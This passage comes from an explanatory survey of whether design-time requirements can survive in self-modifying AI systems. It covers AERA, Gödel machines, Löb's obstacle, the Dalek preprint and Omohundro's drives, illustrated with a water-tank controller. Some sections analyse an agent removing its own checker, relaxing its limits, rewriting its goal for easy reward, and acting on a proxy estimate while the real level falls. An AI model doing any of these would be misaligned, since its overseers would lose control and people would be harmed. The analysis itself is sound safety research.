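| Turns observed | About 17 | About 8,000 |
| Errors reported afterwards | 0 | 0 |

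The seed contained commands for moving a hand, grabbing, releasing and pointing, along with models of what these commands do. It also contained categories for sensory data, such as colour and type of object, and a few top-level goals. One goal was to please the interviewer, which the developers defined as getting the interviewer to say "thank you" or ask a new question. In the second experiment, they added rewards for speaking when the system was the interviewee and for getting the other person to speak when it was the interviewer.

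S1 learned to order words correctly, to take turns, to point when saying "there" and to use "it" for an object someone had already mentioned. It had also seen the interviewer interrupt near the end of an interview that was about to exceed its time limit. When a human interviewee deliberately answered the first questions slowly, a situation S1 had never encountered, S1 interrupted because it predicted that the interview would overrun. This is some evidence that S1 had learned what interrupting achieves and was not just replaying a sequence.

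The team looked for errors by watching videos of the sessions. They also used t-pattern analysis, a statistical method that finds series of events recurring with similar timing. One pattern of 49 events appeared when two humans talked, when S1 asked the questions and when S1 answered them, and it covered 77 percent of the combined time. The human conversations contained somewhat more complex patterns. The analysis supports the claim that S1 reproduced the rhythm and structure of the interviews, but it does not show that the answers were right. The evidence for that is the team's own judgement of the videos.

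Nivel and colleagues write that the results show "without doubt" that S1 mastered the communication methods it observed. But a short record without errors is weak evidence of reliability. In the second experiment, the recordings of S1 in each role lasted tens of minutes. The observed conversations ran at about 400 turns an hour, so half an hour contains about 200 turns. Even if the turns were independent, 200 turns without an error could not rule out an error rate of one in 67 turns. That rate would be fine for an interview about recycling but not for most safety requirements.

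The experiments provide little evidence about whether requirements hold as a system grows. The team describes straining only one constraint, the time limit, and breaking it would have harmed nobody. S1 interacted with the same people it had observed, and the speech recognizer was restricted to 100 words. The developers had implemented the ability for S1 to model and control its own operation, but S1 did not use it. The paper does not report the size of the seed or the learned code, so the experiments cannot confirm the earlier estimate that such systems will write several hundred times more code than they receive.

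The authors also acknowledge that the work is too recent to show that the approach scales up, and that S1 has difficulty with hidden causes because it learns only from surprises in what it observes. In the water system, a hidden cause might be a leak in a buried pipe.

### What air traffic control would require

In *Requirements for General Intelligence* (2018), Bieger and Thórisson started from arrival control, the air traffic control job of managing the flow of incoming aircraft while keeping them a minimum distance apart. Major errors are unacceptable in this job, and they worked out what a learning system would need before controllers could trust it with part of the work. They then assessed eight approaches to AI, including AERA, by examining their designs, without running any of them on the task.

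They grouped the requirements under four headings. The system must be able to learn from many kinds of teaching, build up knowledge over its lifetime without losing what it knew, cope with change, and be understandable. Some of the detailed requirements bear directly on guarantees:

- Users can switch off any task or subtask that the system has learned.
- The system estimates how far it can rely on itself in a given situation, and a human receives a notification when its confidence is low.
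- If the minimum separation between aircraft changes, someone can tell the system and it adapts almost at once.
- People can read the learned rules and trace decisions, and individual functions are small enough for automatic verification.

A designer can build all of these in before release without knowing what the system will learn. They make it easier for people to notice and limit a failure, but they do not ensure that aircraft stay apart.

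Bieger and Thórisson judged that neural networks fail almost every requirement. They rated AERA and NARS well. NARS is a reasoning system that, like AERA, is designed to work with insufficient knowledge and resources. AERA's small models are readable and its goals are explicit, so people can trace a decision at any level of detail. Bieger and Thórisson also reported that AERA is highly complex, poorly documented and difficult to use. Thórisson helped design AERA, so an independent assessment would be stronger evidence.

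Large language models can often pick up a new task from one or a few examples in their instructions, although Bieger and Thórisson ruled out learning from a single example in neural networks. Their complaint that nobody can read a network's internal values as reasons has held up better.

Small, readable models are an advantage, but the advantage shrinks as they accumulate. An engineer might verify a single model in minutes, but a system with 5,000 models has about 12.5 million pairs that might interact, and the requirement to keep aircraft apart concerns what all the models do together. Bieger and Thórisson recognize a version of this problem in NARS, whose reasoning traces can become too large for a person to understand, and they say AERA's issues are similar.

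Switching off a learned subtask may also be harder than it sounds, because different skills in AERA share the same small models. Removing the models behind one skill could damage another, so users would need to suppress the goal and leave the models in place.

### Whether self-inspection makes a system predictable

In the 2014 interview with Muehlhauser, Thórisson argued that systems like AERA will be more predictable than hand-written software, partly because hand-written software is difficult to test. His other reason was that the meaning of an ordinary program's operations exists only in its designers' minds, so the program cannot analyse how it achieves its goals and therefore cannot look for better ways to achieve them. He said that a system that inspects and models its own operation can do both.

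He added that AERA uses explicit logic, so people can "open the hood" and look inside. He thought its self-correcting mechanisms might make such systems more trustworthy than any nuclear power plant engineers could build by present methods, and he considered the fears of more pessimistic researchers irrelevant to his group's work. He also said the research was only half finished and called the existing system "seemingly predictable". These caveats fit the evidence better than the power plant comparison does, because the interview prototype had not used self-modelling to control itself.

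This claim is in tension with the warning by Thórisson and colleagues, two years earlier, that self-programming without good guiding principles adds ways to go wrong, though Thórisson could reply that self-modelling supplies such a principle. The editorial says that systems need to be aware of the limits of their own knowledge. It also says that a hand-crafted system is likely to fail unpredictably if its environment changes even slightly in unforeseen ways, so it does not favour hand-written software either.

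Another passage in the editorial, which compares approaches to self-programming, is harder to reconcile with the 2014 claim. It lists autocatalytic systems, the family that gives AERA the first word of its name, among those whose derived goals may become logically independent of the original ones, and among those whose learning may never stabilize. Both properties make it harder to predict from the seed what the system will eventually do.

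Much of the disagreement comes from not specifying who is supposed to predict the system's behaviour. A self-model helps the system predict its own behaviour, and readable models help an engineer who inspects the system today predict what it will do this afternoon. Thórisson gives good reasons to expect both kinds of predictability. But a design-time guarantee requires the designers to predict, before release, how next year's controller will behave, and neither kind of model lets them do that.

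Engineers could test the stronger claim by building a self-modelling controller and a hand-written one for the same task, then predicting before release how each would respond to a set of unfamiliar situations a year later. If their predictions were more accurate for the self-modelling controller, Thórisson would be right on this point. The interview experiments tested how well S1 performed, not how well engineers could predict its behaviour.

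### Testing a system while it grows

If designers cannot predict a grown system from its seed, they might supervise its growth instead. Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber proposed this in *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers*, a chapter in the conference volume *Artificial General Intelligence*, edited by Steunebrink, Wang and Goertzel (2016). Research on self-improvement usually focuses on whether a system can prove that a given change to itself is beneficial and safe. They object that this leaves out where the proposed change comes from and how anyone could build a system able to evaluate it. Their alternative, experience-based AI, concentrates on educating the system, and they work towards a theory of tests that would measure how well it has understood what it was taught.

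The project aimed for safety as well as ability. Its summary, published in *AI Researcher Bas Steunebrink* (Kumar, 2016), starts from the danger that highly intelligent machines might break important constraints by modifying themselves. It expresses doubt that mathematical proof could deal with this danger and proposes testing the machines under pressure as they grow. *How Can AI Learn to Be Safe?* (Davey, 2016) describes a role for teachers, who would correct unwanted behaviour while the stakes are still low.

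In a 2017 talk with the same title as the AERA paper by Nivel and colleagues, Steunebrink said that self-modifications suited to this plan should be small and add to the existing program. The system should treat them as tentative, rate them over time and be able to undo them. He also distinguished the people who build the initial system from those who teach it. This distinction matters for responsibility because a well-designed seed could still grow into a bad controller under a careless teacher.

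The proposal improves on a single test before release. If each change is small, most of the evidence about the previous version probably still applies to the new one, so engineers do not have to start over. But small risks add up. If each change had a 1 percent chance of introducing a fault that the tests miss, the chance that no such fault had entered would be about 67 percent after 40 changes and about 5 percent after 300. Repeated testing helps only if later tests can catch what earlier ones missed, so the teachers have to keep inventing new ones.

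The ability to undo a change is valuable too, but it only restores the program. Going back to last week's controller does not drain a flooded street. The teachers would therefore do most of their work on a simulated tank, where a flood does no harm. Any guarantee they gave would then depend on the controller behaving the same way with real pipes and households.

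## Proving that a requirement survives every rewrite

If a requirement holds at the start and every permitted change provably preserves it, it holds after any number of changes. Computer scientists call such a property an invariant. *Dalek* (Xie, 2026), a preprint about self-modifying agents, explains why a system that runs unattended needs one. A demonstration can establish that a system once rewrote itself successfully, but a claim about what stays true however often it changes has to rest on how the system is built.

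### One argument for all successors

The simplest such argument is a proof by induction. The designers supply a first program and a checker, which is a fixed piece of software that decides which program may run. A proposed successor takes over only if it comes with a proof of two claims, and the checker verifies the proof:

- Starting from any state that the requirement allows, the successor never leaves the allowed states.
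- The successor cannot alter the checker, or install another program without going through it.

Before release, engineers prove both claims for the first program. If both claims hold for the running program, the second claim means that its successor must have passed the checker, so both claims hold for the successor too. The same step applies to every later successor. The engineers therefore know that both claims hold for the controller's fortieth program, even though they never see it.

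For the tank, let *L* be the level in percent and let the program choose a change *u* each second:

next level = *L* + *u*, with −2 ≤ *u* ≤ 2.

A program is then a rule for choosing *u*, and the first claim becomes that if 10 ≤ *L* ≤ 90, then 10 ≤ *L* + *u* ≤ 90. Suppose the first program fills at full speed (*u* = 2) at any level up to 88 and holds the level steady (*u* = 0) above that. The highest level it can reach is 88 + 2 = 90, so it passes. A rewrite that always fills at full speed would raise the level from 89 to 91, so no valid proof of the claim exists and the checker rejects the rewrite. The old program keeps running until a rewrite passes, so a slow or failed check does no harm. The claim has to cover every allowed level because a successor starts at whatever level its predecessor left. A program that is safe starting from a half-full tank might not be safe starting at 89 percent.

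*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* lists three inputs that any formal verification needs, which are a model of the system (in the example, the rule for choosing *u*), a model of its environment (the equation for the next level) and the property to verify (the limits). The equation is the most doubtful of the three. Engineers traditionally guard against an inaccurate environment model by including more behaviour than the environment can produce, but the paper warns that in complex surroundings this raises so many false alarms that verification becomes useless. If the tank's engineers allowed for a leak of up to 3 points a second, which is more than the inlet can replace, no program would pass verification.

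The same paper holds that anyone verifying a learning system must either account for its future changes beforehand or verify it again as it changes. The induction combines both options. Engineers make the general argument at design time, and the checker verifies each particular proof at run time.

The guarantee then depends on the checker being sound, and self-modification makes rare errors more dangerous. Suppose a bug causes the checker to accept a bad program once in a million proposals. A system that generates proposals automatically and installs whatever passes would have about a 63 percent chance of installing a bad program within its first million proposals.

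### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem, published in 1953, rules out a tool that could check whether any given program meets the requirement without anyone having to supply a proof. The theorem concerns partial computable functions, which are the functions that programs compute, including programs that run forever on some inputs. If a set *S* contains some but not all of these functions, no algorithm can take an arbitrary program and always determine correctly whether the function it computes belongs to *S*.

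The theorem covers what a program computes, not how it is written, so a tool can still decide whether a program has fewer than 1,000 lines. It does apply to the tank requirement, because a controller computes valve settings from gauge readings, and only some of the functions it could compute keep the tank within its limits.

The tank also shows why no algorithm can determine, for every controller, whether it is safe. Take any program *q* and build a controller that, at second *n*, simulates the first *n* steps of *q*. The controller holds the level steady if *q* has not stopped by then, and fills the tank at full speed if it has. This controller is safe exactly when *q* never stops. An algorithm that could determine whether any given controller is safe could therefore also determine whether any given program ever stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

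Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, replies that the theorem is about infinite domains, whereas a real machine deals with a limited number of events in its lifetime. He is right that the theorem does not apply to a finite controller, but this helps very little in practice. A controller with 64 kilobytes of memory has 2⁵²⁴²⁸⁸ possible states, far too many to examine one by one.

The theorem still allows a checker that may reject safe programs. Such a checker inspects only the proof that comes with a program, line by line, and rejects the program if any line fails to follow. If the axioms are true and the rules of inference are valid, it accepts no unsafe program. However, it also rejects safe programs for which nobody has found a proof. For example, it would reject a neural network that had learned ten years of demand patterns but came without a proof, even if the network would never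 choose a bad valve setting.

How much this costs depends partly on how successors are written. Suppose the network proposes a change *v*, and a last line of code replaces it with

*u* = max(10 − *L*, min(90 − *L*, *v*)).

Then *L* + *u* lies between 10 and 90 whatever the network proposed, and the proof takes one line. A system that writes its own successors can aim for programs that are easy to prove things about, which human programmers seldom do. This approach works well for limits on a water level, but it is much less helpful for requirements that a single line of code at the end can't enforce, such as getting enough water to every household during a drought.

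### Code that changes in memory

The second claim, that a successor cannot tamper with the checker, is difficult to prove with standard methods, which assume that a program's code stays fixed in memory while it runs. *Certified Self-Modifying Code* (Cai, Shao and Vaynberg, 2007) drops this assumption and treats instructions as ordinary data that other instructions may overwrite. Its method uses separation logic, which lets someone prove things about one region of memory while knowing that the others stay untouched. Cai, Shao and Vaynberg proved the method sound in Coq, a program for checking mathematical proofs, and used it to certify examples that run on ordinary processors.

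Self-modification does not by itself rule out proof. In this work, though, people write the program and its proof together, before the program runs, and can describe the changed code in the proof. Nobody can do that for a controller that will write new programs from experience it has not yet had. Such a controller can still use the method to prove that a new program, whatever else it does, never writes to the part of memory that holds the checker.

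### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a design for a system with no fixed checker. It can rewrite any part of its software, including the part that looks for proofs, but only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement.

The machine's initial program, *p*, consists of an ordinary problem solver, which acts on the environment, and a proof searcher, which runs alongside it. The searcher works from a set of axioms, *A*, that describe:

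- the hardware, meaning how each instruction changes the machine's memory;
- the initial program, including the searcher itself;
- what the designers know about the environment, for example that it follows one of a given set of probability distributions;
- rewards, and the costs of actions and of computation;
- the utility function *u*, typically the expected sum of future rewards;
- arithmetic and probability theory.

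A program can contain its own description without circularity, much as some programs can print their own text. The searcher tries out small programs that generate proofs. These programs can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference or recording what a part of memory currently contains, so they cannot add an invalid step. A recorded fact of this last kind covers only the contents of memory. For example, if the gauge register holds the number 50, proving that the tank is half full requires a further axiom about the gauge.

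The machine switches to a new program when the searcher proves a theorem of this form:

*u*[*s*(*t*₁) with *switch* = 1, *Env*(*t*₁)] > *u*[*s*(*t*₁) with *switch* = 0, *Env*(*t*₁)].

Here *s*(*t*₁) and *Env*(*t*₁) are the states of the machine and its environment at a time *t*₁, set slightly in the future to leave time for checking. The left side covers the case where the machine switches to the new program at *t*₁, and the right side covers the case where it keeps running *p*. Schmidhuber also describes a version with ≥ in place of >, which allows any rewrite that provably makes things no worse.

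His optimality theorem holds for any formalizable utility function, provided that *A* is consistent. It states that if the machine switches after proving such a theorem, then switching has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find a different rewrite later. The right-hand side of the inequality is the utility of continuing with *p*, which already includes the value of all the rewrites *p* would find later, so the inequality would be false if waiting were better.

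Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite "globally optimal". This is a strong condition because it rules out accepting a small gain if the machine would soon have found a larger one. But it compares the new program only with what this particular searcher would find in the time it has. If the searcher is slow, searching longer would gain little, so a mediocre rewrite can be optimal.

Consistency is also too weak an assumption for what people would want from the theorem. For example, the axioms might limit changes in the water level to 2 points a second, even though someone has fitted a pump that moves it by 3. *A* is still consistent, because its axioms do not contradict each other, but the machine can prove false things about the tank. People who rely on the machine need the axioms to be true, and no proof inside *A* can establish that. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) makes the related point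 that agents based on logical proof must still assume a prior distribution over environments. Schmidhuber himself notes that physical hardware makes errors, so a realistic machine's theorems would be true only with some probability.

A proof that a rewrite raises expected utility also doesn't show that a requirement still holds. Suppose the designers assign 1 unit of utility to each unit of water delivered and subtract 1,000 for a flood. A rewrite delivers 5 more units of water but adds a 0.1 percent chance of flooding, which lowers expected utility by 1 unit. The net expected gain is 4 units, so the machine should switch, even though this makes the requirement to stay below 90 percent less secure. Schmidhuber allows other utility functions, including worst-case ones, so designers could avoid this by giving any breach of the limits a lower utility than every alternative. The guarantee would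 then come from their choice of utility function rather than from the optimality theorem.

The machine does not preserve the second claim of the induction either. Schmidhuber notes that if endlessly repeating one simple action earns the most reward, the machine may delete most of its initial software, including its proof searcher. Asked what prevents later rewrites from being destructive, he answers that the machine makes the first rewrite only if it is provably useful for all the rewrites that follow from it.

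The search can also take too long. Schmidhuber's initial searcher gives each proof-generating program *w* a share of the running time equal to its prior probability, *P*(*w*). If *w* needs *f* steps to produce the proof, the whole search takes roughly *f*/*P*(*w*) steps. This is as fast as possible if constant factors are ignored, but the factor 1/*P*(*w*) can be huge. If *w* is 20 instructions long and there are 10 kinds of instruction, *P*(*w*) is 10⁻²⁰, and a program that needs only 1,000 steps would turn up after about three million years on a machine that executes a billion steps a second. A better initial searcher, such as a language model that writes proofs, could cut this time enormously, and the optimality theorem holds for any initial searcher. Even so, a realistic machine has to pass over every improvement whose value it cannot prove with the time and memory it has.

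*Can Machines Design?* describes a hypothetical designing machine, a Gödel machine whose problem solver designs hardware or software. The machine may revise its internal requirements, which are only expectations about its environment, according to the rewards it receives. For the tank, "stay between 10 and 90 percent" would be a prediction that staying in this range earns reward. If the level reached 93 one night and the reward did not fall, the machine could relax the limit. This is a sensible way to correct a badly chosen requirement, but the induction relies on the requirement staying fixed. If it drifts, each program might meet the version in force at the time without meeting the original. The paper offers no implementation, and it acknowledges that Gödel machines would probably need an extremely large amount of computation for practical problems of reasonable complexity.

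### Löb's theorem and trust in successors

Schmidhuber's answer about later rewrites assumes that the machine can prove good things about a successor that also acts on proofs. A 1955 theorem by the logician Martin Löb limits how far this is possible.

Let *T* be a consistent theory that includes arithmetic, and let □φ stand for "*T* proves φ". Since proofs are finite strings of symbols, *T* can express this statement. Löb's theorem is that if *T* proves □φ → φ, then *T* proves φ. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) lists the conditions that lead to it. Whenever *T* proves φ, it also proves □φ. It proves that whatever follows from provable statements by a single inference is provable. And it proves □φ → □□φ. With these, the derivation takes four steps:

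1. Construct a self-referring sentence ψ for which *T* proves that ψ is equivalent to □ψ → φ. Gödel's methods allow this for any φ.
2. If ψ is provable, then so is □ψ → φ. If ψ is provable, □ψ is provable too. So *T* proves □ψ → □φ.
3. By assumption *T* proves □φ → φ. Together with step 2, this gives □ψ → φ.
4. But □ψ → φ is equivalent to ψ, so *T* proves ψ and therefore □ψ. With step 3, *T* proves φ.

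Suppose *T* could prove □φ → φ for every φ, which would amount to proving that everything it proves is true. If φ is the statement 0 = 1, then *T* would prove that 0 = 1. So no consistent theory of this kind can prove this about itself. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) puts this in terms of trust: a proof system can trust itself about a statement only if it can already prove that statement.

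To see what this means for a self-modifying system, suppose a controller reasons in *T* and takes an action *b* only if *T* proves *b* → *G*, where *G* is the goal that the tank stays within its limits. It is considering a successor that follows the same rule but finds proofs faster. To approve the successor, the controller wants to prove that whatever action the successor takes will lead to *G*. All it knows is that the successor will take *b* only if *T* proves *b* → *G*. So it needs

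□(*b* → *G*) → (*b* → *G*)

for every action *b* that the successor might take. By Löb's theorem, it can have this only where it can already prove *b* → *G* for itself. It would have to clear each of the successor's possible actions in advance, and if it could do that, it would have no need of a successor that reasons better.

The old program in a simple tank controller could verify the new program's control rule directly, without analyzing how the new program reasons, because checking whether a valve setting is safe takes only one addition. The obstacle matters for systems whose decisions depend on long chains of reasoning that the predecessor cannot anticipate. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), following Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, uses the term Vingean Principle for the requirement that a useful result cover cases where the old system cannot predict what the new one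 will do. Trust must then come from more abstract facts about the new system.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains why it is harder for a system to let a successor act than to use it only to search for proofs. The old system can check each proof as it arrives, but before letting the successor act, it must affirm that every judgement the successor will ever make is correct. One solution the paper suggests is to restrict which parts of its source code the system may rewrite.

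### Why a fixed checker avoids the obstacle

The checker from the induction is a restriction of this kind. It verifies a proof about one particular program and never has to prove that its own theorems are true. The engineers must still move from "the checker accepted a proof that this program is safe" to "this program is safe", but they take that step at design time and outside *T*. Löb's theorem does not prevent people from trusting a theory that cannot prove its own soundness, as mathematicians do whenever they use arithmetic.

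The difficulty returns when the system replaces the checker, though not in every case. Suppose a new checker does the same job in half the time. The old checker can verify a proof that the new one accepts a program only if *T* proves the two claims about that program. This is a fact about how the new software handles strings of symbols, and proving it doesn't require *T* to prove that its own theorems are true. The second claim must then allow such replacements, so that it protects the standard of proof and not one particular piece of code. Schmidhuber's own example of an easy proof similarly involves a change that makes part of the proof searcher twice as fast.

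Under this arrangement the system can find better proofs in *T*, but it can never strengthen its logic by adopting axioms that *T* cannot justify, even good ones. This probably matters little for control software, where engineers seldom need proofs that go beyond ordinary arithmetic and algebra. It matters more for a system meant to take over mathematical research or to reason about successors much more capable than itself.

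The physical axioms are a more pressing problem. Suppose the water company fits a pump that moves the level by 3 points a second. The first program, which fills at any level up to 88, can now raise the level from 88 to 91. Every proof the checker has accepted relied on the old limit, so none of them holds for the new pump. The system cannot deduce from the old axioms that it should adopt a new one. Somebody has to measure the pump and have the authority to change the axioms, and anyone with that authority can also admit a bad program.

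### Ways round the obstacle

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies systems that have to approve their successors by reasoning from their goal, without a rule imposed from outside. An agent "tiles" if its way of deciding leads it to approve successors very similar to itself, goals included, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called the difficulty of approving such successors the Löbian obstacle.

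The obvious workaround is for each successor to reason in a weaker theory than its predecessor, but a system that is supposed to improve would then lose logical strength with every rewrite. Let *T*₀ be ordinary arithmetic, and let *T*ₖ₊₁ be *T*ₖ plus, for each sentence φ, the axiom that if *T*ₖ proves φ, then φ. A program that reasons in *T*ₖ₊₁ can approve one that reasons in *T*ₖ. If the first program uses *T*₃₉, the fortieth uses *T*₀ and can approve only successors that reason in something weaker than ordinary arithmetic. The designers would therefore have to decide at the outset how many rewrites the system may make.

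Yudkowsky and Herreshoff showed that technical devices can avoid this decline. In one, called parametric polymorphism, the agent reasons with a number κ whose value is unspecified. Roughly, if the successor's theory proves something about κ, the agent may conclude the same thing about κ − 1. Each act of trust still involves a step down by one, but since κ has no particular value, the successor can use the same theory as its predecessor. In the discussion of *tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, a blog post that tried to extend the device to infinite values, one contributor stresses that such an agent never discovers anything about κ and can always go on tiling. The post's extension later turned out to contain an error.

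A controller that trusts its successors too much can fall into the procrastination paradox. Suppose it must flush the pipes at some point, with no deadline. If it can prove that its successor will do the job, it has no reason to do it now. The successor reasons the same way about its own successor, so no program ever flushes the pipes, although each had a proof that it would happen. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of problems that arise when agents must reason about themselves as part of the world, contrasts this paradox with the Löbian obstacle, since an attempt to escape one may run into the other. A deadline removes this version of the paradox, because the last program to run before the deadline can't leave the job to a successor. This is another reason to put deadlines into requirements at design time.

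These methods also apply only to fairly limited kinds of agent. The results that Demski and Garrabrant describe mainly cover satisficers, which accept any action they can prove good enough, and similar procedures. The discussion of the blog post adds meliorizers, which look for provable improvements on a fallback plan, but it treats finding the best plan as out of reach. This limitation matters little for guaranteeing a requirement, since an agent can "keep the level between 10 and 90" without finding the best plan.

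Fallenstein and Soares set out the wider programme in *Vingean Reflection* (2015), and in the same year Fallenstein and Kumar carried part of this work into software by implementing a principle of the form "if φ is provable, then φ" in the proof assistant HOL4. To avoid contradicting Löb's theorem, they assumed the existence of a large cardinal, an infinite number so big that ordinary set theory cannot prove it exists. For a version meant for self-replacing systems, they assumed an infinite hierarchy of such numbers. Many set theorists consider assumptions like these reasonable, but a safety engineer using this approach would be relying on them to justify a water controller. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey of self-improving agents, still cites both papers.

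Other researchers have changed the logic or replaced proof with estimates. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* reports that the standard logics of knowledge and belief used in game theory and computer science also run into the obstacle and become inconsistent once agents can reason about themselves. It offers two replacement logics that avoid the problem. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* considers heuristic estimators, which revise a numerical estimate as they receive arguments. The paper finds it plausible that such an estimator could trust itself, because Löb's theorem does not seem to apply to estimates that remain open to revision.

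Demski, Hsia and Rapoport take up a similar observation about probabilistic reasoning, which they credit to Stuart Armstrong. They study agents that maximize expected utility, and say an agent trusts its later self if it does not prefer to modify that later self. Their first theorem concerns an agent that chooses its whole policy before observing anything. If utility depends only on a policy's outward behaviour, such an agent never strictly prefers a policy that involves self-modification, because another policy produces the same behaviour without it and scores equally.

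The authors find this unsatisfying, because nobody could build a capable agent that works out every future decision in a single computation. Their second theorem covers an agent that chooses one action at a time, but it also assumes that the agent's choices never get stuck in a poor combination. They admit that this comes close to assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good, and they describe all their results as preliminary sketches. Both theorems also leave the agent free to modify itself when it is indifferent to the change. Neither theorem concerns any particular requirement, so an agent could satisfy all the assumptions and still violate a requirement, for example by flooding the street every spring.

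### Rules that descendants inherit

Xie's September 2026 preprint returns to the induction and tries to include the rules for making successors in the system itself. It describes Dalek, a design for an agent built from parts that exchange messages. Each machine has a text description from which it can build copies, ledgers that record what has happened to it, and a runtime that delivers messages and writes the ledgers. A language model writes new parts and a compiler tests them. The design follows John von Neumann's 1948 self-reproducing automaton in using the description twice, as instructions for building the offspring and as text to copy into it.

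Xie argues that any claim about an unlimited series of changes places four obligations on a machine:

- A declared boundary, so that everything able to affect the claimed property belongs either to the machine or to a stated list of assumptions about its host.
- A finite language for describing legal machines.
- Explicit rules of change, each of which turns a legal machine into a legal machine.
- Heredity of the rules, so that the machine can represent them, build them into its successors and pass them on.

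Xie uses the first three to prove by induction that every state the machine can reach is legal. Only the runtime writes to the ledgers, each of its seven rules adds only well-formed entries, and a part can change the machine's structure only by sending a request through the runtime.

The fourth obligation concerns replacing the checker. In Dalek, a revised runtime takes effect only in the offspring. During its lifetime, the machine can replace the parts that build and register successors, but each construction uses the parts already installed and a fixed copy of the description. This avoids the circularity of a machine rebuilding the rules it is using, but it does not establish that the revised rules are good. Xie describes a test that an offspring with a new runtime must pass, which compares two descriptions, but the induction relies on what the old runtime does. If a new runtime allowed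 parts to erase ledger entries, the argument would no longer cover that line of descendants. Someone would have to prove again that every rule preserves legality for them, and if the machine itself had to supply the proof, it would face the question of how far it can trust a successor's reasoning.

Xie states that a machine can lose its ability to run, build or reproduce even if every step it takes is legal. If it damages a part it needs for repairs, it may stop in a well-defined state from which it cannot recover. The compiler's tests do not prevent this, because a part that passes them can still fail once it is installed next to different parts.

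The ledgers record only what passes between the machine's parts. If a part reads a file or uses the network directly, the machine keeps no record of it. If one of Dalek's parts operated the tank's inlet this way, the level could rise to 95 percent and every ledger entry would still be in order. Xie notes that covering all physical effects would require stronger assumptions about the host. For the tank, the host would have to make the runtime the only route to the valves, and the definition of a legal state would have to include the limits of 10 and 90 percent.

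## Whether goals set at design time stay in force

A goal that designers set before release can lose its force in three ways. Its text can change, the mechanism that turns the text into decisions can change, or the terms in the text can come to refer to something else. Protecting the text does not prevent the second or third. For example, adding the limits of 10 and 90 percent to the definition of a legal state helps only if "level" still refers to the height of the water after the controller has rewritten itself.

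### A level sensor replaced by an estimate

Designers can protect the requirement's text fairly easily by keeping it in memory that the system cannot write to, much as AERA's designers fixed its mission. As in AERA, though, the system may still change how much influence the text has. A rewritten planner could let the tank run low whenever electricity is expensive, even though the requirement is unchanged in memory.

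A change in what a term refers to can be harder to notice, because it may look like an improvement. Suppose the tank's float gauge sometimes sticks, so the controller replaces it with a learned estimate based on the metered flow in and out. The goal is still 10 ≤ *level* ≤ 90, but *level* now stands for the estimate, which may be more accurate than the gauge on most days. Then a pipe between the tank and the outlet meter starts to leak, lowering the level by 0.02 percentage points a second, and neither meter registers the loss. If the controller balances the metered flows at an estimated 50 percent, the real level falls from 50 to 10 percent in 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes. The estimate stays at 50 throughout, so the controller never violates the goal as its program now represents it.

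If the estimate is never wrong by more than *e* points, keeping it within the limits guarantees only that

10 − *e* ≤ *L* ≤ 90 + *e*,

where *L* is the real level. So a guarantee about the water needs a bound on *e*, which no amount of protection for the goal's text can supply.

### Why a rational agent would keep its goals

Designers might not need to protect a goal if the system itself had reason to protect it. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that almost all sufficiently advanced goal-seeking systems would protect their goals from modification and their measures of success from corruption. An agent considering a change to itself predicts what will happen with and without the change, then compares the two futures by its present goals. A successor with different goals would work towards something else, so the agent will almost always judge a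 change of goals to be bad. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a chess robot that resists learning checkers because it would then play less chess.

Omohundro discussed three exceptions in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of his conference presentation of the argument. An agent's goal might refer to itself, such as maximizing the time its stored utility function is zero. An agent might also adopt a desire to retaliate even when doing so harms it, and reveal this to its rivals to deter them. Or it might save storage by deleting parts of its goal that it expects never to use. He considered this last case unlikely, but a water controller with little memory might delete its drought rules after ten wet years.

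He also said that early systems may have goals buried in their algorithms, and that they would want to make these goals explicit before changing themselves. Making the goals explicit could change them, because many different utility functions are consistent with a system's past behaviour, and these may imply different behaviour in new situations.

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler reject the claim that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. They argue that an agent is instrumentally irrational if it fails to take the means to a goal it has, and that an agent can't fail in this way with a goal it has already abandoned. One reply is that the agent decides to abandon the goal while it still has it, and a mechanism that selects actions by their predicted effect on that goal would reject the decision. These positions are compatible, since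 a particular mechanism may never select a change that rationality permits. A guarantee therefore depends on the mechanism. One that looks only one step ahead, for example, gives the agent no reason to protect the goal it will have two steps from now.

The argument also does little to justify the step from what would help an agent to what the agent will do. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) finds this gap in the parallel argument that agents will try to preserve themselves. An agent may have many final goals, so predicting its behaviour requires an account of how it weighs them. Similarly, keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, but the agent may still give up that goal for something it values more.

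### Three agents that can change their goals

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned Omohundro's argument into theorems. In their model, an agent chooses an action at each step and also chooses the program or utility function it will use at the next step. It then receives a percept, which is whatever its sensors deliver. A utility function *u* assigns each history a score between 0 and 1, and the agent values a plan at

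E[ *u*(now) + γ *u*(one step later) + γ² *u*(two steps later) + … ],

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later scores count for less. The paper considers three agents, which differ in whose utility function they put into this sum and which program they expect to be choosing the later actions.

| Agent | Utility function that scores the future | Program it expects to act later | Result |
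|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Its current one (expecting the new one gives the same result) | Seeks out changes to its goal |
| Ignorant | Its current one | Its current one | Is indifferent, so may damage itself by accident |
| Realistic | Its current one | The one it will have then | Makes only harmless changes |

Suppose the controller receives a reward of 1 for each day the tank stays within its limits and γ is 0.9, so a perfect record has a value of 10. Its current program succeeds on 90 percent of days and has a value of 9. A rewrite would replace the goal with one that awards 1 every day whatever happens, and the new program would leave the tank outside its limits every day. A hedonistic controller values the rewrite at 10 and adopts it. An ignorant controller expects its current program to stay in control, so it values both options at 9 and might choose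 either. A realistic controller predicts what the new program would do and scores it by the old goal, so it values the rewrite at 0 and rejects it.

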